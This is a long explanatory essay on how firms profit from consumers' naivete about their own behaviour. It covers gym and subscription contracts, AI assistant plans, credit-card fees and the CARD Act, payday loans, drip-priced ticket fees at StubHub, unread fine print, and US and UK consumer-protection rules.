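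The survey is small, and the clubs recorded visits by different people from those who made the forecasts. Pressure from sales staff could also explain much of the pattern. Still, average attendance was below 4.75 visits a month in 23 of the study's 24 groups, defined by age, sex and club, so an unusual sample of shoppers is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

### Paying after the last visit

Monthly members could cancel by sending a note or telling the front desk. On average, they let 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and the end of the contract, and paid $187 in fees for that time. For one member in five, the gap was at least four months. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a person with ordinary preferences who had given up on the gym would wait less than five days to cancel, even if doing so took $10 worth of effort.

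Present bias can produce some of this delay. Suppose cancelling takes $10 of effort and each day of waiting wastes $2.33, a thirtieth of a $70 fee. With a β of 0.75, cancelling tomorrow feels like 0.75 × ($10 + $2.33), or $9.25, which is less than the $10 of effort needed to cancel today. A naive member puts it off, expecting to do it tomorrow, and makes the same calculation the next day.

But a member who cancelled after the 10th of the month also owed the next month's fee. By the same arithmetic, missing that deadline would feel like losing $60 to avoid $10 of effort, so even someone with this much present bias would cancel in time if they remembered the date. Members who paid for months after their last visit had probably forgotten about the contract, at least in part.

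Comparing monthly members with annual members shows how much automatic renewal matters. After adjusting for differences such as age, monthly members were 17% more likely to still be enrolled after 14 months, even though they pay extra for the freedom to leave. By the 27th month, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Annual members also overestimated how often they would go, and paid $15.22 per visit in their first year. But over their whole membership they paid about as much per visit as they would have with ten-visit passes, because their contracts expired and those who had rarely gone tended not to sign up again.

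### Letting customers sort themselves

A gym can't tell which customers will forget to cancel when they sign up, but their choice of contract can reveal how naive they are. Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler showed this in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (2006). In their model, everyone's preferences will change after signing, but people differ in how likely they think this is. When a monopolist offers a menu of contracts, relatively sophisticated customers pick one that commits them to a sensible choice, while relatively naive customers pick one that looks generous if they behave as they expect but is expensive if they don't.

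Balzer and Young, who build on this model, give the example of two loans, one with fixed repayments and one with low minimum payments and the option to repay early. The naive borrower takes the flexible loan, planning to repay early, but then makes only the minimum payments.

The same thing can happen with a subscription. Suppose a service is worth $30 to people in the first month and nothing afterwards, and the seller offers two plans. One costs $30 and ends automatically after a month. The other costs $20 a month until the customer cancels. A naive customer expects to cancel on time, so she takes the second plan, but she forgets for three more months and pays $80 in total. A sophisticated customer who is just as forgetful foresees the $80 and takes the $30 plan.

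Neither customer wants the other's contract, so the seller earns $80 from one and $30 from the other without knowing anything about them in advance. The sophisticated customer gets no cross-subsidy, unlike the hotel guest who brings her own phone. Only people who cancel on time would gain from the $20 plan, and Eliaz and Spiegler's model includes no such people.

### What happens when a bank replaces a card

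Gym records show when a member stopped going. For most subscriptions, an outsider sees only the payments, which look the same whether or not the customer still wants the service. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) worked around this problem using records from a large American card network.

Subscriptions normally renew until the subscriber cancels. But when a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card, the seller usually needs the new details, and payments stop unless the subscriber provides them. If everyone who paid for a service wanted it and could easily enter the new details, replacing a card would have little effect on how many people stayed subscribed.

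Subscribers were much more likely to stop paying when their payment card was replaced. This was true for all ten services in the study, which included entertainment, home security, retail goods and newspapers. The share of original subscribers still paying fell by about 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, and by about 8 points a month around a card replacement. Purchases of groceries and petrol on the new card returned to their old level, so the subscribers had not simply moved their spending to another card.

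To estimate what these drops imply for revenue, Einav and colleagues assume that subscribers reconsider a service only in some months, and always when a new card forces them to. They estimate that, without a new card, the average subscriber has an 18% chance of reconsidering in a given month, or about once every five or six months. This inattention raises sellers' revenue by an average of 87% over what they would earn if everyone reconsidered every month. The gain is 14% for the service with the most attentive customers. For another service it is 230%, because subscribers stayed for 14.2 months instead of the 3.9 they would have stayed if they had paid attention.

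A second version of the model assumes that people pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance. It fits the data nearly as well and gives an average gain of 120%. The card records can't separate the two causes, though Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger one. They cite a consumer survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated what they spent on subscriptions each month.

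All these figures cover only people who signed up. If some customers know they will forget to cancel, automatic renewal may keep them from signing up at all, and they would not appear in the card records.

### The readers who stayed away

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, looked for these missing customers. The researchers randomly varied the trial subscription shown to 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99.

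With automatic renewal, 35% fewer readers took out any subscription during the promotion. Both kinds of offer would have been equally popular if readers had ignored what would happen after the trial or had been sure they would cancel in time.

Readers who accepted automatic renewal behaved much like the gym members. Those who paid full price after the trial hardly used the website, and in any month when they would have preferred to cancel, there was an 85% chance they didn't. At first this helped the newspaper, and subscription rates after the trial were 20 to 38% higher in the automatic-renewal groups. But the gap shrank as people cancelled, and after a year it had reversed. Over 20 months, automatic renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23%. Some readers seem to have resented the offer and avoided the newspaper long after the promotion ended.

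Miller and colleagues then estimate how many readers foresaw their own failure to cancel. Between 35 and 55% of readers cancel when they want to. Among the rest, 83 to 92% foresee that they will fail to cancel, so roughly 4 to 11% of all readers fail to cancel without foreseeing it. The model assumes that people foresee either their whole problem or none of it, so a reader who foresees half is counted as one or the other.

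This is far less naivete than the gym study suggests, but the gym data cover only people who signed a contract. Miller and colleagues estimate that naive readers are up to five times as common among those who accept automatic renewal as among readers in general. A firm that studies its own subscribers will therefore see many naive customers and none of the people it deterred from subscribing.

A firm may also draw the wrong lesson from its sales figures. Among readers who accepted a trial, the share who stayed on as paying subscribers for at least a month was 1,200% higher with automatic renewal. A manager who compared only these readers would think the policy was very successful. This may help explain why automatic renewal is so common even where it loses customers.

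The experiment suggests that a rival could profit from sophisticated customers by selling a subscription that ends automatically. The rival would not have to educate anyone, so the curse of debiasing would not arise. Miller and colleagues also simulated which readers the newspaper should have offered automatic renewal. A reader's predicted naivete was only a weak guide to the better offer, so targeting naive readers would have helped the newspaper little. The experiment did not test a menu like Eliaz and Spiegler's, in which each reader chooses between the two contracts.

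### Paid AI plans

The usual paid plan for an AI assistant is a lot like a gym contract. The user pays a flat monthly fee until she cancels, with no extra charge per question up to a limit. In 2025 Anthropic sold Claude Pro for $20 a month or $200 a year, so a year cost ten monthly fees, as it did at the New England clubs.

How well the gym model fits depends on what the user wants from the assistant. Someone who subscribes to learn Spanish or build a website has to make an effort now for a benefit later. The model predicts that she will overestimate how much she will use the plan and so find a flat fee appealing. Someone who subscribes for work she has to do anyway has much less room to misjudge her use. A flat fee can also attract people who predict their use accurately. Grubb points to research in which people who especially dislike losses prefer flat rates because their bill never surprises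 them.

AI services also differ from gyms in their costs. One more visit costs a gym little, but every answer from an AI model uses computing power, and a heavy user can cost the company more than she pays. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it much more than expected. This is the opposite of what happens at gyms, at least among the keenest users. In the formula, the best price per use rises with the cost k. If a visit in the gym example cost the gym $8 instead of $5, the best price per visit would be $3.

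AI companies often use limits instead. A subscriber who reaches the limit may have to wait, switch to a weaker model or buy more. Grubb describes the same design in mobile data plans, where customers who use up their allowance face extra charges or slower service. Like many phone customers, an AI user may predict her average use correctly but not how much it varies. If her plan covers 200 long tasks a month and she needs 300 in one month and 100 in the next, she runs out in the busy month and wastes half the allowance in the quiet one. She gets an average of 150 tasks a month for a price she accepted for 200.

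Grubb reports a simulation in which requiring phone companies to warn customers before they reached their plan's limit would not have helped customers between 2002 and 2004, once the companies had adjusted their prices.

Annual plans may be riskier for AI users than they were for gym members. The gym's annual contract expired, so members who rarely went could simply let it lapse. AI companies' annual plans generally renew automatically, so a subscriber who forgets the renewal date pays for another year. Subscribers also commit to one company's models for a year, when a rival may release a better one within months.

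Unlike a gym member, who can't get in without paying, someone who cancels an AI subscription can often keep using a more limited version for free. If a subscriber now asks only a few questions a week but forgets to cancel, she might be paying the whole monthly fee for something she could get for free. She may not notice, because she is still using the product.

All of this is prediction, because neither study measured how many people pay for an AI plan they no longer use. Einav and colleagues' payment records end in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the newspaper experiment concerned a product that readers already knew. Researchers could apply the same method to card records for AI plans, and AI companies could count their inactive subscribers directly. Until someone publishes such figures, the 87% gain from other subscriptions is at best a rough guide, since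 the gain varied more than tenfold among the ten services in that study.

### Rules on cancelling

Since 2010, US federal law has required online sellers to disclose the terms of automatically renewing subscriptions, obtain customers' informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further with its "click to cancel" rule, which required sellers to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the agency had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs and benefits.

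The 2010 law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, still applies. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case over how it enrolled people in its Prime subscription and how hard it made cancelling. In December 2025 the FTC asked for public comments on a petition to begin work on a new rule. Some states have stricter laws. Since July 2025 California has required sellers to send an annual reminder and let customers cancel the same way they signed up.

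In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives subscribers a right to leave easily, a cooling-off period after a free trial or an annual renewal, and reminders, generally every six months. The government postponed the start of these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest, so they may not yet be in force.

Making cancellation easy helps people who have decided to leave, but it does little for those who have forgotten they are paying. If Einav and colleagues are right about inattention, forgetting is the larger problem. Reminders can help, but subscribers who ignore them keep paying. Einav and colleagues simulate a stronger measure that requires subscribers to actively choose every six months whether to continue. In their inattention model, this removes 45% of the extra revenue from inattention, assuming that prices and the number of sign-ups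 stay the same. The newspaper experiment suggests that sign-ups would rise, because people who know they are forgetful would no longer need to avoid subscribing.

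## Credit cards: who pays for whom, and what limits on fees did

Credit-card customers can overlook a fee, or they can know every fee and still expect to pay their bills sooner than they will, much as gym members expect to exercise more than they do. In *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) modeled borrowers who understand the whole contract and misjudge only their own future behavior. In their model, even when competition drives lenders' profits to zero, a borrower who slightly overestimates her future patience can lose as much as one who has no idea that she is impatient.

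### A loan that is cheap if you repay early

Suppose a borrower takes out c today and repays q next month and r the month after. When she signs, she values the loan at c − k(q) − k(r), where k is the burden of a repayment and grows faster than the amount repaid. When the first instalment falls due, present bias leads her to multiply the burden of the later one by β, which is less than 1, so she picks the repayment plan with the smallest k(q) + βk(r).

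Suppose, for example, that the burden of repaying x thousand dollars in one month is x²/2 thousand dollars, that β is 0.5, and that lenders pay no interest on the money they lend. Under competition, a sophisticated borrower gets a $2,000 loan that she must repay in two instalments of $1,000. A naive borrower gets $3,000 and a choice between two repayment plans.

| | Sophisticated borrower | Naive borrower expects | Naive borrower gets |
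|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | $2,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| First repayment | $1,000 | $1,732 | $1,000 |
| Second repayment | $1,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Burden of repaying | $1,000 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Gain from the loan | $1,000 | $1,500 | $500 |

The lender would lose $1,268 if the borrower repaid early, but it can safely offer that option because she will choose to repay late. When the first instalment falls due, the early plan feels to her like a burden of $1,500. The late plan feels the same, because she counts the $500 due now in full but the $2,000 due a month later at only half. The lender therefore only has to make the late plan a few cents more attractive. She puts off paying $732 and owes $2,000 a month later.

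A borrower who believes her β will be 0.51 expects the late plan to feel like $500 + 0.51 × $2,000, or $1,520, so she signs believing she will repay early. A borrower who thinks she has no present bias at all signs the same contract and loses the same amount, because the lender designs the plans around the borrower's true β and needs her to be only slightly wrong about it.

The lender lends $3,000 and collects $3,000, so it earns nothing. The naive borrower is $500 worse off than the sophisticated one because she borrows too much and repays too much of it late.

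By the same arithmetic, the loss falls from $500 to about $56 if her β is 0.75, which is closer to the experimental estimates. It also falls to about $56 if her β is 0.5 but she thinks she is equally likely to be more or less patient than that. A borrower can therefore be right about herself on average and still lose. A borrower who only ever underestimates her patience loses nothing, because lenders can't profit from that mistake.

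If lenders can't tell sophisticated borrowers from naive ones, they offer both the same contract. Sophisticated borrowers then choose the early repayment plan, and naive borrowers' late payments subsidise it. Heidhues and Kőszegi give the example of a shopper buying a television on six months' interest-free store credit. She picks the nicest set she thinks she can just pay off in time, and if she is even slightly naive, she misses the deadline.

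Many real contracts look like this. A typical credit card charges no interest to customers who pay the whole bill on time, but when Heidhues and Kőszegi wrote, leaving even $1 unpaid usually meant interest on every purchase. More than half of American subprime mortgages had a penalty for early repayment, along with payments that soon rose so high that many borrowers had to refinance and pay the penalty. If borrowers were merely unsure when they could repay, and knew it, lenders should instead sell expensive loans with flexible dates, as airlines sell expensive flexible tickets to business travelers. The model fits ordinary mortgages less well, because they have simple payments and few penalties even though their borrowers are presumably impatient too.

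Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest banning large penalties for small delays. Suppose the lender had to charge a single interest rate on whatever the borrower put off. At the rate that suits a sophisticated borrower, someone who believed her β was 0.51 would expect a last instalment of about $987 and pay $1,000. She would also borrow close to the right amount. Lenders would extend less credit, as opponents of such rules warn, but in the model this helps borrowers who were borrowing too much. Very naive borrowers might still misjudge themselves badly. If lenders can't tell borrowers apart, sophisticated ones would lose their subsidy, and all borrowers would oppose the ban because they all believe they are sophisticated.

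### Who pays for the rewards

In 2019 the largest American banks paid cardholders $35 billion in cash back, points and air miles. Agarwal, Presbitero and colleagues (2022), in *Who Pays for Your Rewards?*, used records of nearly all American credit cards to work out who ends up ahead. For each cardholder they subtracted interest and fees from the value of the rewards. They then compared reward cards with similar cards that paid no rewards, looking at customers of the same bank who lived in the same area and had similar incomes and credit scores. (The scores are FICO scores, which summarise a person's debts and repayment history.)

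| Credit score | Average monthly effect of a reward card | Low-income cardholders | High-income cardholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 660 | −$5.40 | −$2.60 | −$12.80 |
| 660 to 720 | −$6.80 | | |
| 720 to 780 | +$7.30 | | |
| Above 780 | +$16.00 | +$9.70 | +$20.10 |

About $15.1 billion a year moves from cardholders with low credit scores to those with high ones. The people who lose most have high incomes and low scores, while low-income cardholders with excellent scores gain overall. This pattern doesn't match the usual complaint that the poor pay for the rewards of the rich.

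The transfer does run from poorer to richer places, and average gains are also higher in areas with more education and fewer Black residents. Shops may also raise prices to cover the fees banks charge them on card purchases, so people who pay cash would pay more without earning rewards. An earlier study that Agarwal, Presbitero and colleagues cite estimated this separate transfer at $149 a year for each household that uses cash.

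A low credit score doesn't prove that someone is naive, because people also fall behind on payments when they lose a job. Two further results suggest that mistakes play a part. When banks raised a customer's credit limit, spending rose more on reward cards than on other cards at every score, but only people with scores above 720 raised their repayments to match. Among people with several cards from the same bank, those with lower scores put more of their repayments towards one card while still owing money on another that charged more interest.

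Neither result shows what the cardholders believed. Kuchler and Pagel, in *Sticking To Your Plan*, come closer by comparing the debt people planned to pay off with the amount they paid. They used income and spending records to classify people as sophisticated or naive, and found that sophisticated people's plans predicted their later payments better than naive people's plans did.

### What happened when Congress limited the fees

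The Credit CARD Act of 2009 limited some credit-card fees and required banks to tell customers more about the cost of repaying slowly. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) measured the effect of both, using monthly records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest American card issuers.

Before the law took effect, customers with credit scores below 620 paid about 21% of their average balance in interest each year and another 23% in fees. They were the banks' most profitable group, even though many never repaid. The banks lost money on customers with middling scores but made money on those with the highest, because shops pay the bank a fee on each purchase. So careful cardholders, unlike the hotel guest who brings her own phone, are not always a burden to the business that serves them.

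From February 2010, a bank could charge a customer for exceeding her credit limit only if she had agreed to such fees in advance. From August, it could charge no more than $25 for most late payments, or $35 if she had also paid late in the previous six months. Small-business cards were exempt, although the same banks issue them and the owners guarantee the debt personally. Fees on the two kinds of card had moved together before the law, so fees on business cards show roughly what would have happened to consumer fees without it. Comparing the two helps separate the law's effects from those of the recovery from the financial crisis.

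Fees fell by 5.3% of the average balance, or $57.69 per account a year, for customers with credit scores below 660, and by 0.5%, or $7.59, for those with higher scores. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues estimate that the limits saved American cardholders $11.9 billion a year.

Most of the saving came from fees for exceeding the credit limit, which nearly disappeared. Banks still let most purchases over the limit go through but stopped charging the fee. Customers paid late about as often as before, but the fee was smaller. Part of the saving on late fees faded as people who paid late more than once became liable for the $35 fee.

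Critics had predicted that banks would recover the lost fee revenue elsewhere. In theory they should recover all of it if competition has already driven their profits to zero, or if customers notice every fee and respond only to the total price. The best estimate is that banks recovered none of it through higher interest, though the data can't rule out that they recovered up to 61%. Other fees showed no sign of rising either. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* also mentions a study of a cap on the fees shops pay for debit-card purchases, which found that banks recovered about 30% of the lost revenue.

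Price floors may help to explain why card companies recovered so little of the lost fee revenue through other charges. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka point out in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets* that when firms can't usefully cut the headline price any further, a limit on the hidden price comes out of their profits. They also warn of side effects. A cap on cash withdrawal fees, for example, could lead banks to install fewer cash machines.

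The law had no measurable effect on credit limits or on how much people borrowed, whereas Heidhues and Kőszegi's model predicts that a ban on large penalties would reduce borrowing. This is a loose test of the model, since the law only limited some of the penalties in it. The records also end in December 2011, too early to show whether banks later invented new fees.

The disclosure rule did much less. It required monthly statements to show how long a customer would take to clear her debt if she made only the minimum payments, and how much she would need to pay each month to clear it in three years. The share of accounts paying close to the three-year amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Even if all of these customers would otherwise have paid nothing, the rule saved at most $57 million a year in interest, about a two-hundredth of what the fee limits saved.

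Other disclosures might do more. Many people who banked online never opened the statement that contained the new figures. Those who did still had to find the money to make larger payments, whereas the fee limits lowered their bills automatically.

### Payday loans and the case for a ban

Payday loans are small, expensive loans due within weeks. Americans borrowed $35 billion this way in 2016 and paid $6 billion in interest and fees, according to Allcott and colleagues. If borrowers wrongly expect to get out of debt quickly, a ban might protect them.

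Earlier evidence seemed to support this. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite Skiba and Tobacman's finding that most payday borrowers eventually default, but only after paying a lot to keep the loan going. Skiba and Tobacman calculated that only people who were partly naive about their impatience would wait so long to default. Allcott and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing borrowers' predictions with what they later did. Only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, and the rest were right on average.

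A ban is therefore hard to defend on the ground that borrowers don't understand the loans. It would protect some newcomers from a mistake but take loans away from experienced borrowers who know roughly what they will pay. Some of those experienced borrowers may still be impatient and borrow more than they would have wanted beforehand. Limiting how many times in a row someone can renew a loan would address that problem more directly than a ban.

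Despite this finding, the market could still harm some borrowers. Borrowers can be right on average while some are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and the optimists can still lose money. Experienced borrowers may also have learned to predict their borrowing by paying for loans they didn't expect to need.

### When a bigger loss makes people look harder

Payday borrowers may learn because their mistake is expensive and they make it repeatedly. Balzer and Young assume that larger losses lead more people to make the effort to learn, and they express the resulting trade-off between depth and reach in a formula. Let x be the depth of exploitation, measured against what a sophisticated customer gets, and let F(x) be the share of customers who find it worth becoming sophisticated at that depth. A monopolist chooses x to maximise

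[1 − F(x)] × [x − L(x)]

The first bracket is the reach, and the second is the extra profit on each naive customer. L(x) is the value lost because the firm has to distort the product to exploit her.

Suppose an evening's gambling costs a casino $40 to provide. A customer values it at $100 on the night but at nothing in the long run. With $10 worth of effort, 92 out of 100 customers could work out that they will give in to temptation. The other eight would need more than $100 worth.

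A casino with no rivals could offer each of its 100 potential customers a short session, a tenth of an evening, for $10. Nobody would bother to think about so small a loss, so all 100 would buy, and the casino would earn $6 from each, or $600. If it sold only whole evenings for $100, 92 customers would see the danger and stay at home. It would earn $60 from each of the other eight, or $480. It therefore chooses the short session, and its customers lose $1,000 in total.

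Competing casinos have to make offers that look attractive in advance. One might charge $40 for the evening and promise $60 to any customer who decides not to gamble. A naive customer expects to collect the $60. When the evening comes, gambling is worth $100 − $40 = $60 to her, so a slight extra inducement is enough to make her gamble. A rival that sold only a tenth of an evening, priced at its cost of $4, could promise at most $6 for not gambling, because its customers would skip gambling to collect anything higher. Naive customers prefer the promise of $60, so the rival attracts none of them.

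Under competition, the eight naive customers lose $40 each, and the other 92 each put $10 worth of effort into protecting themselves. The total loss is $1,240, compared with $1,000 under monopoly, even though the number of naive customers has fallen from 100 to eight. Competition is less likely to do harm when the product is good for people, as with gyms, because sophisticated customers gain from lower prices, whereas in the casino example the best they can do is stay at home.

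Education can backfire too. Suppose a free course teaches 25 of the 92 customers who could have worked out the problem for themselves. The casino monopolist now earns only 75 × $6 = $450 from the short session, less than the $480 it can earn from the whole evening, so it switches. The eight naive customers then lose $100 each, and 67 others each put in $10 worth of effort to avoid that loss. The total loss rises from $1,000 to $1,470. The naive customers suffer because the course has reached people whose caution had kept the casino to the short session, whereas in Kőszegi's example of partial education, the remaining naive buyers suffer because the headline price rises. A course for the eight who find it hardest to learn would not have this effect.

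Rescuing customers later, for example with a cooling-off period, gives them less reason to be careful at the start. If such a rule rescues half of those who remain naive, the 92 will risk a loss of up to $20 before making the effort to understand. The monopolist can then sell a session twice as long for $20. The rule rescues half the customers, but the other half lose $20 each, so the total loss is still $1,000. In one of Balzer and Young's own examples, rescuing more of those who remain naive makes customers worse off until the share rescued reaches about 53%.

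A limit on the loss itself works better in the casino example. If the law stopped the monopolist from taking more than $5 from anyone, none of the 100 naive customers would make the effort to understand, but their total loss would fall to $500.

The model assumes that firms can write any contract they like, that each customer is either fully naive or fully sophisticated, and that anyone who makes the effort to understand succeeds. Its most doubtful assumption is that people who don't know about their mistake can still judge correctly how much they would save by discovering it. Balzer and Young acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may know they are prone to such mistakes in general, or that the model is a simplified version of a slower process of learning from experience and advice. But a borrower who is sure she will repay early has little reason to think her card will cost her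 much. If people underestimate what they stand to lose, firms can exploit them more before they make the effort to understand.

Some evidence also suggests that higher stakes change behaviour less than the model assumes. Balzer and Young cite an experiment by Enke and colleagues in which very high stakes made people try harder but improved their decisions only a little. The CARD Act cut a typical late fee from about $40 to $25, which could have made some cardholders less careful, but they did not start paying late more often. The late-fee evidence is weak, because people who pay late for lack of money would not respond to the fee either way.

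## Ticket fees: what happens when the full price is shown first

The repayment figures on American credit-card statements had little effect, partly because many customers never opened the statement. A fee on a ticket website's checkout page is much harder to miss, because buyers must go through that page to pay. But people still buy more tickets, and more expensive ones, when the fee first appears at checkout than when every price on the site includes it.

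StubHub, an American website where people resell concert and sports tickets, measured the difference in August 2015. Blake, Moshary and colleagues analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2020).

### Half the visitors saw the fee last

Since January 2014, StubHub had included its charges in every price on the site. Buyers paid a fee of 15% of the ticket price, plus any shipping and handling. For the experiment, the company randomly split its several million American visitors in half. It assigned each browser to a group the first time that browser was used to open an event's page.

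One group continued to see full prices, with a prominent notice that these included all fees. The other group saw prices without fees while browsing, and saw the total only at checkout, after choosing a ticket. A ticket that cost $115 with fees was listed at $115 for the first group and $100 for the second.

| Earlier visits to StubHub | Share of visitors | Extra revenue when the fee came last | Increase in the chance of buying |
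|---|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 67% | 21.5% | 15.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 27% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 10 or more | 6% | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 20.6% | 14.1% |

People who saw the fee last also bought better seats. Those who bought anything spent 5.4% more than buyers who saw the full price first, and were more likely to choose one of the first four rows. Showing a percentage fee last hides part of the cost of an upgrade. With a 15% fee, moving from a $100 seat to a $200 seat looks like $100 more but costs $115 more.

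The 5.4% probably understates this effect. Showing fees late also attracts buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing, and Blake and colleagues expect these buyers to choose cheaper seats, which would lower the average. They calculate that more expensive purchases account for at least 28% of the extra revenue.

Frequent visitors also responded, but less than new ones. They may differ from other visitors in income or in how much they like live events, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much they had learned. A better test came on 1 September, when StubHub began showing fees late across the whole site. If one encounter were enough to learn from, buyers who had already seen late fees during the experiment should have spent less than buyers seeing them for the first time. Over the next three months, the two groups spent about the same.

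In a 2012 experiment, StubHub showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer games and late fees for the rest. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets to the games with full prices. Because the display varied by match, this experiment avoids a possible objection to the one from 2015, that late fees only made people buy sooner and take seats that visitors in the other group would have bought later. With so few games, the 2012 estimate is much less precise than the one from 2015.

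### Why people pay a fee they have just seen

Many people in the late-fee group changed their minds at checkout. Of those who reached the last page before payment, 18.5% bought, compared with 33.4% in the group shown the full price first. But visitors in the late-fee group, who saw lower prices at first, were 19% more likely to click on a ticket. Many more of them must then have gone on from the ticket's page to checkout, because more of them bought in the end.

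The buyers who stayed faced a price 15% higher than they had thought. Someone who wanted to spend $100 could go back and look for a ticket listed at $87, but fewer than a quarter of the late-fee group went back to look at other seats. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) mentions other field evidence that buyers tend to keep a choice they made on a low base price after the full price appears. Blake and colleagues suggest loss aversion as a reason. By the time the fee appears, the buyer may already think of the seats as hers, so giving them up feels like a loss. The experiment didn't test this directly.

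It did produce evidence that late fees make comparison harder. Visitors in the late-fee group were twice as likely as the others to look at three or more listings. A buyer who returns to the list sees prices without fees again, so she has to add 15% to each one or take another ticket to checkout to see its total. This difficulty would also explain why experience helps so little. A frequent buyer may know that a fee is coming and still not work it out for 20 seats. The late fee can affect her choice even though she isn't naive in the sense of holding a false belief.

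Revealing a fee late doesn't always raise sales. Blake and colleagues cite an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues with over 34,000 customers of a German cinema, which hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people started to buy, but more gave up when they saw the total, and the two effects cancelled out. The results may differ because cinemagoers have usually picked one film, so they have little to compare and no better seats to upgrade to, though the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

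StubHub's extra revenue doesn't measure harm. Some of the additional buyers may have been glad they went, and some visitors who left when they saw full prices may have bought the same seats elsewhere. Ticketmaster and other sites also added their fees at the end. This put a site that showed full prices at a disadvantage, because buyers compared its full price with a rival's partial one, and it looked more expensive even if it charged the same. StubHub told visitors that its prices included everything, and still earned less from them. The curse of debiasing can't explain this, because buyers can't avoid the fee by knowing about it.

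### Terms that almost nobody opens

Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, says disclosure works only if more people read the information and reading it affects what they decide. People usually don't read the terms of a standard contract. Ticket buyers readily see a fee shown late in the purchase, but seeing it only partly affects their decision.

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for paid software opened the licence agreement. In a 2009 version of the study, which covered 66 companies, half of those who opened a licence left the page within 29 seconds. The average licence was about 2,300 words long and would take eight to ten minutes to read.

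These figures come from companies that put the licence on their website but did not make buyers click "I agree" during checkout, so the figures measure how often people choose to open it. Shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free programs, where they had more reason to be suspicious, but even then almost nobody did.

Lawyers and economists had often argued that a few careful readers protect everyone else. If a company can't tell who reads the terms, it has to offer good terms to all its customers or lose the readers. In the hotel example, by contrast, informed guests benefit at the expense of naive ones. But this protection requires a substantial number of readers. In an example by the legal scholars Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, a third of buyers is enough. Bakos and colleagues estimated that offering one term that favours buyers, a promise of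 maintenance and support, would cost a software company more than losing every reader. That would probably still be true if ten times as many buyers read the terms.

The study shows that making software licence terms easier to find is unlikely to help much. Opening a licence took one click, and comparing two sellers took a few more. The later version concludes that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding the terms. The study doesn't show that the licences are bad, because companies may still offer fair terms to protect their reputations.

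### The federal fee rule

Since 12 May 2025, an FTC rule has required American sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the total price wherever they show any price. It covers hotels, venues, resellers, travel agents and platforms such as Airbnb. The FTC first proposed a rule for the whole economy, but narrowed it to these two industries before adopting it by four votes to one (Kelley Drye, *FTC Releases Narrowed Junk Fees Rule for Ticketing and Lodging*).

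The staff guide to the FTC's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* gives the example of a resort that charges $199 a night plus a mandatory resort fee of $39. The resort must now advertise $238, and although it may also list the two parts separately, the total has to be the most prominent price. Sellers may leave out taxes, shipping and optional extras at first, provided they disclose them and show the final amount before asking for payment. They may not leave out "handling" charges, or treat an extra as optional if the customer has to untick a box to avoid it. They also can't describe a charge vaguely as a "service fee" or "convenience fee".

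The rule doesn't limit the total price, so a hotel can still charge whatever it likes for a room and change its rates with demand. The rule also doesn't stop Gabaix and Laibson's hotel from advertising a room price that leaves out its overpriced extras, because guests choose whether to buy them.

StubHub was one of the first companies to pay under the rule. The FTC alleged that between 12 and 14 May 2025 the site failed to show total prices on the first three pages where a price appeared, including for National Football League tickets in the days before the league announced its schedule. StubHub agreed to pay $10 million, which will go to people who bought tickets on those days. According to *StubHub Gets Ticketed by the FTC*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the complaint alleges that StubHub publicly supported the rule and briefly complied, then went back to partial prices when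 it saw that full prices put it at a competitive disadvantage. The FTC's chairman said the company fixed the problem immediately after a warning letter. The case settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, but the alleged motive is what StubHub's own experiment would predict.

In July 2026 the travel-booking company Hopper agreed to pay $35 million over claims that it hid fees in its booking process and preselected a tip for customers. The money goes to customers, and the settlement includes no civil penalty, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Settles with Hopper Over Hidden Fee Practices* (2026). The FTC has also begun to press for full prices outside the two industries. Hudson Cook's *FTC Announces $10 Million Settlement with Ticket Sale Website* mentions warning letters to 97 car dealerships and 13 property-management software suppliers, and early work on a rule for rental housing fees.

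### What sellers do when every price is complete

California went further than the federal government. Its law SB 478, in force since July 2024, requires advertised prices in most industries to include all mandatory charges. Restaurants and bars are exempt if they display their fees clearly wherever they show prices. The California Attorney General's *SB 478* page says the law doesn't change what a business can charge. Skift (2024) reported that Airbnb responded by showing Californians the total before taxes from the start, while other Americans still had to turn that view on.

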